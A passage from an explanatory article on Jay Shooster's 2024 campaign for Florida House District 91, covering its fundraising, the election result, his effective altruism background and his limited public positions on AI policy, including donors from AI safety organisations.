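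The article's main point was right, but it overstated two details. It said Shooster had raised $300,000 within a month of entering the race, although his committee had been collecting money since April. It also said all his top contributors lived outside Florida, but a retiree in Boca Raton gave $10,000, as much as several of the technology donors it named.

By early October 2024, Shooster had reported nearly 1,400 contributions, more than half of them from outside Florida. Out-of-state donors probably gave an even larger share of the money, because many of the largest gifts came from New York, New Jersey and California. Many of these donors belonged to the effective altruism movement, and some worked in AI.

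In April and May 2024, by contrast, Shooster raised $32,000, mostly from individuals, the overwhelming majority of whom lived in South Florida, according to Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster leads April-May fundraising push for HD 91 with $32K haul*. But those two months brought in only about 3 percent of the money he eventually raised, and the largest cheque, for $5,000, came from California.

Gossett-Seidman's money came overwhelmingly from Florida, much of it from companies and interest groups. Her donors included U.S. Sugar, Florida Power & Light, Disney and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. In the last quarter of 2023, three of her 23 contributions came from individuals, compared with all 84 of Shooster's.

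Finance records show that Shooster could not have run so expensive a campaign on local money, and that he shared a good deal of the money he raised with his party. They are much weaker evidence of what he wanted to do in office. They list a donor's name, address and amount, but not whether a Californian gave to unseat a Republican, out of concern for farmed animals or simply because they knew Shooster. They also don't show whether a donor asked for anything or whether Shooster agreed. He never held the seat, so there are no votes to compare with the donations.

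The records also contain mistakes. The University of Central Florida's guide *Campaign Finance Database* explains that the state's database reproduces reports as candidates and committees filed them, including wrong codes and blank entries. Shooster's list of payments spells one consulting firm's name two ways, so a search for the correct spelling would miss some of the payments.

### The result

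On 5 November 2024 Gossett-Seidman won by 52,858 votes to 44,051 (54.5 to 45.5 percent). Pollack reported that she attributed her victory to her work in the Capitol and to "hard work and knocking on doors".

Turnout was much higher than in 2022 because 2024 was a presidential election year. Shooster won 7,690 more votes than Thomson had, but Gossett-Seidman gained 13,874, and her margin grew from 3.5 points to 9.1. Shooster led in only about a quarter of the precincts. He did well among people who voted by mail, but Gossett-Seidman led among early voters in most of the district.

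By Pollack's figures, Shooster spent about $953,000, or nearly $22 per vote he received, and Gossett-Seidman spent $232,000, or a little over $4 per vote. If Shooster's total includes the $175,000 he gave to the House Democrats, it overstates what he spent on his own race. His spending did not overcome the district's move to the right. It may have kept the margin from growing further, but the result alone doesn't show whether it did.

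Other Democrats in the county had mixed results. In District 93 the Democratic incumbent, Katherine Waldron, lost by 348 votes. In District 94 Rachelle Litt, a former mayor of Palm Beach Gardens, received 44.9 percent, almost the same share as Shooster. Democrats held District 89 by less than three points and District 90 by about twelve. Across Florida, Republicans won 85 of the 120 House seats, one more than they held before the election. Shooster's race was among the least close of the eighteen decided by less than ten points.

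## AI policy work, supporters and public positions

Shooster was publicly involved in effective altruism several years before he had any known connection with AI. He discussed effective altruism and animal advocacy on the animal-rights podcast ARZone with Casey Taft, a Boston University psychiatry professor who co-owned a vegan publishing house. The conversation was probably in 2016 or 2017, since his biography for it lists the NYU fellowship and his job at Just Security.

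The same biography shows that he was already an animal activist as well as a human-rights lawyer. He had worked at the Nonhuman Rights Project, which asks courts to recognise rights for animals such as chimpanzees. He also belonged to the legal working group of Direct Action Everywhere, a protest network, and organised for NYC United for Animals. The biography does not mention AI.

An effective altruism group co-sponsored Shooster's 2019 talk on animal law at Harvard, and in 2024 Florida Politics wrote that he had "long been involved" with the movement. He did not mention effective altruism in his Ballotpedia survey. He donated a kidney to a stranger in 2019, as some effective altruists do, but he cited the Jewish principle of *tikkun olam*, or "healing the world", as his reason.

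### The fellowship at Florida Atlantic University

By June 2023 Shooster was a fellow at Florida Atlantic University's Center for the Future Mind. He has not explained in any known statement why he took up AI, though he plausibly came to it through effective altruism.

The Center has more philosophers and scientists than policy specialists. Florida Atlantic University lists its core team as two philosophers, a psychologist and an assistant director. The fellows include the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram and Stuart Hameroff, who works on quantum theories of consciousness. A few have titles closer to Shooster's field, including Kyle Kilian (AI and global catastrophic risk) and Jonathan Iwry (technology, law and policy). Shooster is not on the list, so his fellowship has probably ended.

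What he did at the Center is unclear. His campaign credited him with advocating responsible AI regulation and the ethical use of AI in society, according to a launch announcement reported in Florida Politics' *Democratic Boca Raton lawyer files to challenge Republican freshman Representative*. Sixteen months later, Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster crosses $800K raised, spends almost half that in a month* described his work at the Center in almost the same words. The second description may well come from the first, in which case both rest on the campaign's account. Neither mentions a bill he worked on or an official he tried to persuade.

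No paper, draft law or testimony from the fellowship has been found. It is also unclear whether the post was paid or how much of his time it took. According to a photo caption in Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster says he's raised nearly $300K* (2023), he wanted to bring "legal expertise" on consumer protection, animal welfare and AI to the legislature. His court cases are evidence of expertise in the first two, but all his known cases as a consumer lawyer were about food.

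### What he told voters about AI

Shooster made his fullest known statement on AI in the Ballotpedia survey he submitted on 11 September 2024. Asked which policy areas he cared about most, he put reproductive freedom and the cost of living first, then said he was "also passionate about the regulation of AI in the state of Florida". He did not include AI among his three key messages in the previous answer.

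In the rest of that answer, Shooster said that, as a fellow, he was dedicated to making sure that "potentially transformative technologies like AI are proactively addressed", and that this meant "policies that promote safe and ethical AI development". He also wanted Florida's schools and universities to help make the state a leader in the "responsible innovation and deployment" of AI.

This commits him to very little. "Proactively" suggests that he wanted rules before serious harm occurred, but he did not say what they should require or which companies they should cover. "Safe and ethical" could address concerns about AI systems that escape human control, biased hiring software, or chatbots that give children bad advice. Shooster may have used "transformative" in its everyday sense, or as people who work on AI safety often use it, for systems that could change society as much as the industrial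 revolution did.

Shooster named no bill or committee for AI in the survey, though he listed the gun laws he supported and the subcommittee he wanted to join to work on insurance.

In his other known remark to voters about AI, Shooster said Florida should "lead the way" in public investment in AI and alternative proteins, according to Florida Politics. This doesn't contradict the survey, since a state can both fund and regulate a technology. He did not say whether the money would go to research on making AI systems safer or to subsidies for companies racing to build stronger ones, a difference that would matter to someone worried about AI.

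Shooster did not list AI among his issues when he entered the race in June 2023. He also did not mention it that October, when he said in Florida Politics' *Democratic challenger in newly red south Palm Beach County district posts $80K* (2023) that voters were talking to him about inflation, insurance rates and women's rights.

### Donors from AI research and effective altruism

At least four people who worked in AI or for an effective altruist funder gave Shooster large sums.

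| Donor | Amount | When | Work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todor Markov | $10,000 | By early July 2023 | Machine learning researcher, OpenAI |
| Evan Hubinger | $5,000 | April or May 2024 | Research scientist, probably at Anthropic |
| Eli Rose | $8,000 | September or early October 2024 | Senior program associate, Open Philanthropy |
| Eric Neyman | $5,000 | September or early October 2024 | Researcher, Alignment Research Center |

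The Capitolist reported Markov's employer. Florida Politics described Hubinger only as a research scientist in California and a member of the effective altruism movement, but he is almost certainly the AI safety researcher of that name who was then at Anthropic. Florida Politics also linked Rose and Neyman to the movement and reported that they wrote the two largest cheques that month.

OpenAI and Anthropic build advanced AI systems. The Alignment Research Center is a nonprofit that studies how to make such systems act as people intend. Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker that funded work on farmed animals and global health as well as AI, so it is unclear from Rose's employer alone which of Shooster's interests attracted him.

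Together they gave $28,000, less than 3 percent of the almost $1.1 million that Pollack reported. People in AI probably gave a larger share than this, because the news reports named only some donors and often gave vague occupations. Between July and September 2023, for example, Shooster received $5,000 from someone "working in tech" in San Francisco and $4,000 from a software engineer in Pittsburgh.

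One of the largest gifts he received seems to have come from the animal advocacy side of effective altruism. Li Physiatry, a New Jersey medical practice owned by Constance Li, gave $15,000, more than any of the four donors in the table. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a Constance Li who is probably the same person describes becoming an animal advocate at 12 and later choosing medicine to have more money to give away. Li has also written there about animal advocacy "in the Age of AI", so even this donor is hard to assign to a single cause.

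### Was he an AI-safety candidate?

The label fits some of his supporters better than it fits his campaign. Shooster held an AI policy post, told voters he wanted AI regulation and took money from people who worked on AI safety. But he left his views on AI out of his main campaign messages, and he did not explain in the survey what he planned to do about it.

However, a candidate has good reasons to put a technical subject low on the list. Most people in Boca Raton were more worried about insurance bills, and a legislator can take up AI after winning. In the survey, Shooster said he hoped to be remembered for bipartisan solutions to "extremely important and neglected problems" and for causes without a powerful interest group behind them. Effective altruists use much the same tests to choose their causes. He may have been thinking of AI or farmed animals, but he didn't mention either.

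In October 2025, Neyman urged AI safety donors to support Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. The label fits Bores much better than Shooster. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill that set safety rules for the largest AI developers, while Shooster had no comparable bill to show donors. That December, Neyman estimated that a donation to Bores would do about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety nonprofit. Neyman's advice about Bores does not explain why he had donated to Shooster a year earlier.

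### After the election

Shooster has no known AI policy work since November 2024, and there is no known article or interview in which he discusses AI liability, the legal rules that decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. He may have said more on social media. His lawsuits are a poor guide to what he would propose, because they concerned what companies told shoppers, and an AI system could injure someone even if the company had described it honestly.

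Florida legislators considered SB 482, a proposed AI Bill of Rights, in 2026. *Mind the Gap*, in the University of Miami Law Review, warned that the bill raised unresolved questions about compelled speech, the liability of intermediaries and possible conflict with federal policy. The proposal had stalled by 1 May, according to WEDU PBS's *Florida This Week*.

AI safety supporters put much more money into a Florida congressional race that year. Before the August primary in the state's 25th district, "pro-safety" super PACs spent $764,854 supporting Scott Singer, a former mayor of Boca Raton, and $715,675 opposing Daniel Franzese, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The $1.48 million total was more than Shooster raised from all his donors and about 50 times what the four in the table gave him. Super PACs may spend without limit but must act independently of the candidate,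 whereas Shooster's donors gave to committees that worked with his campaign.
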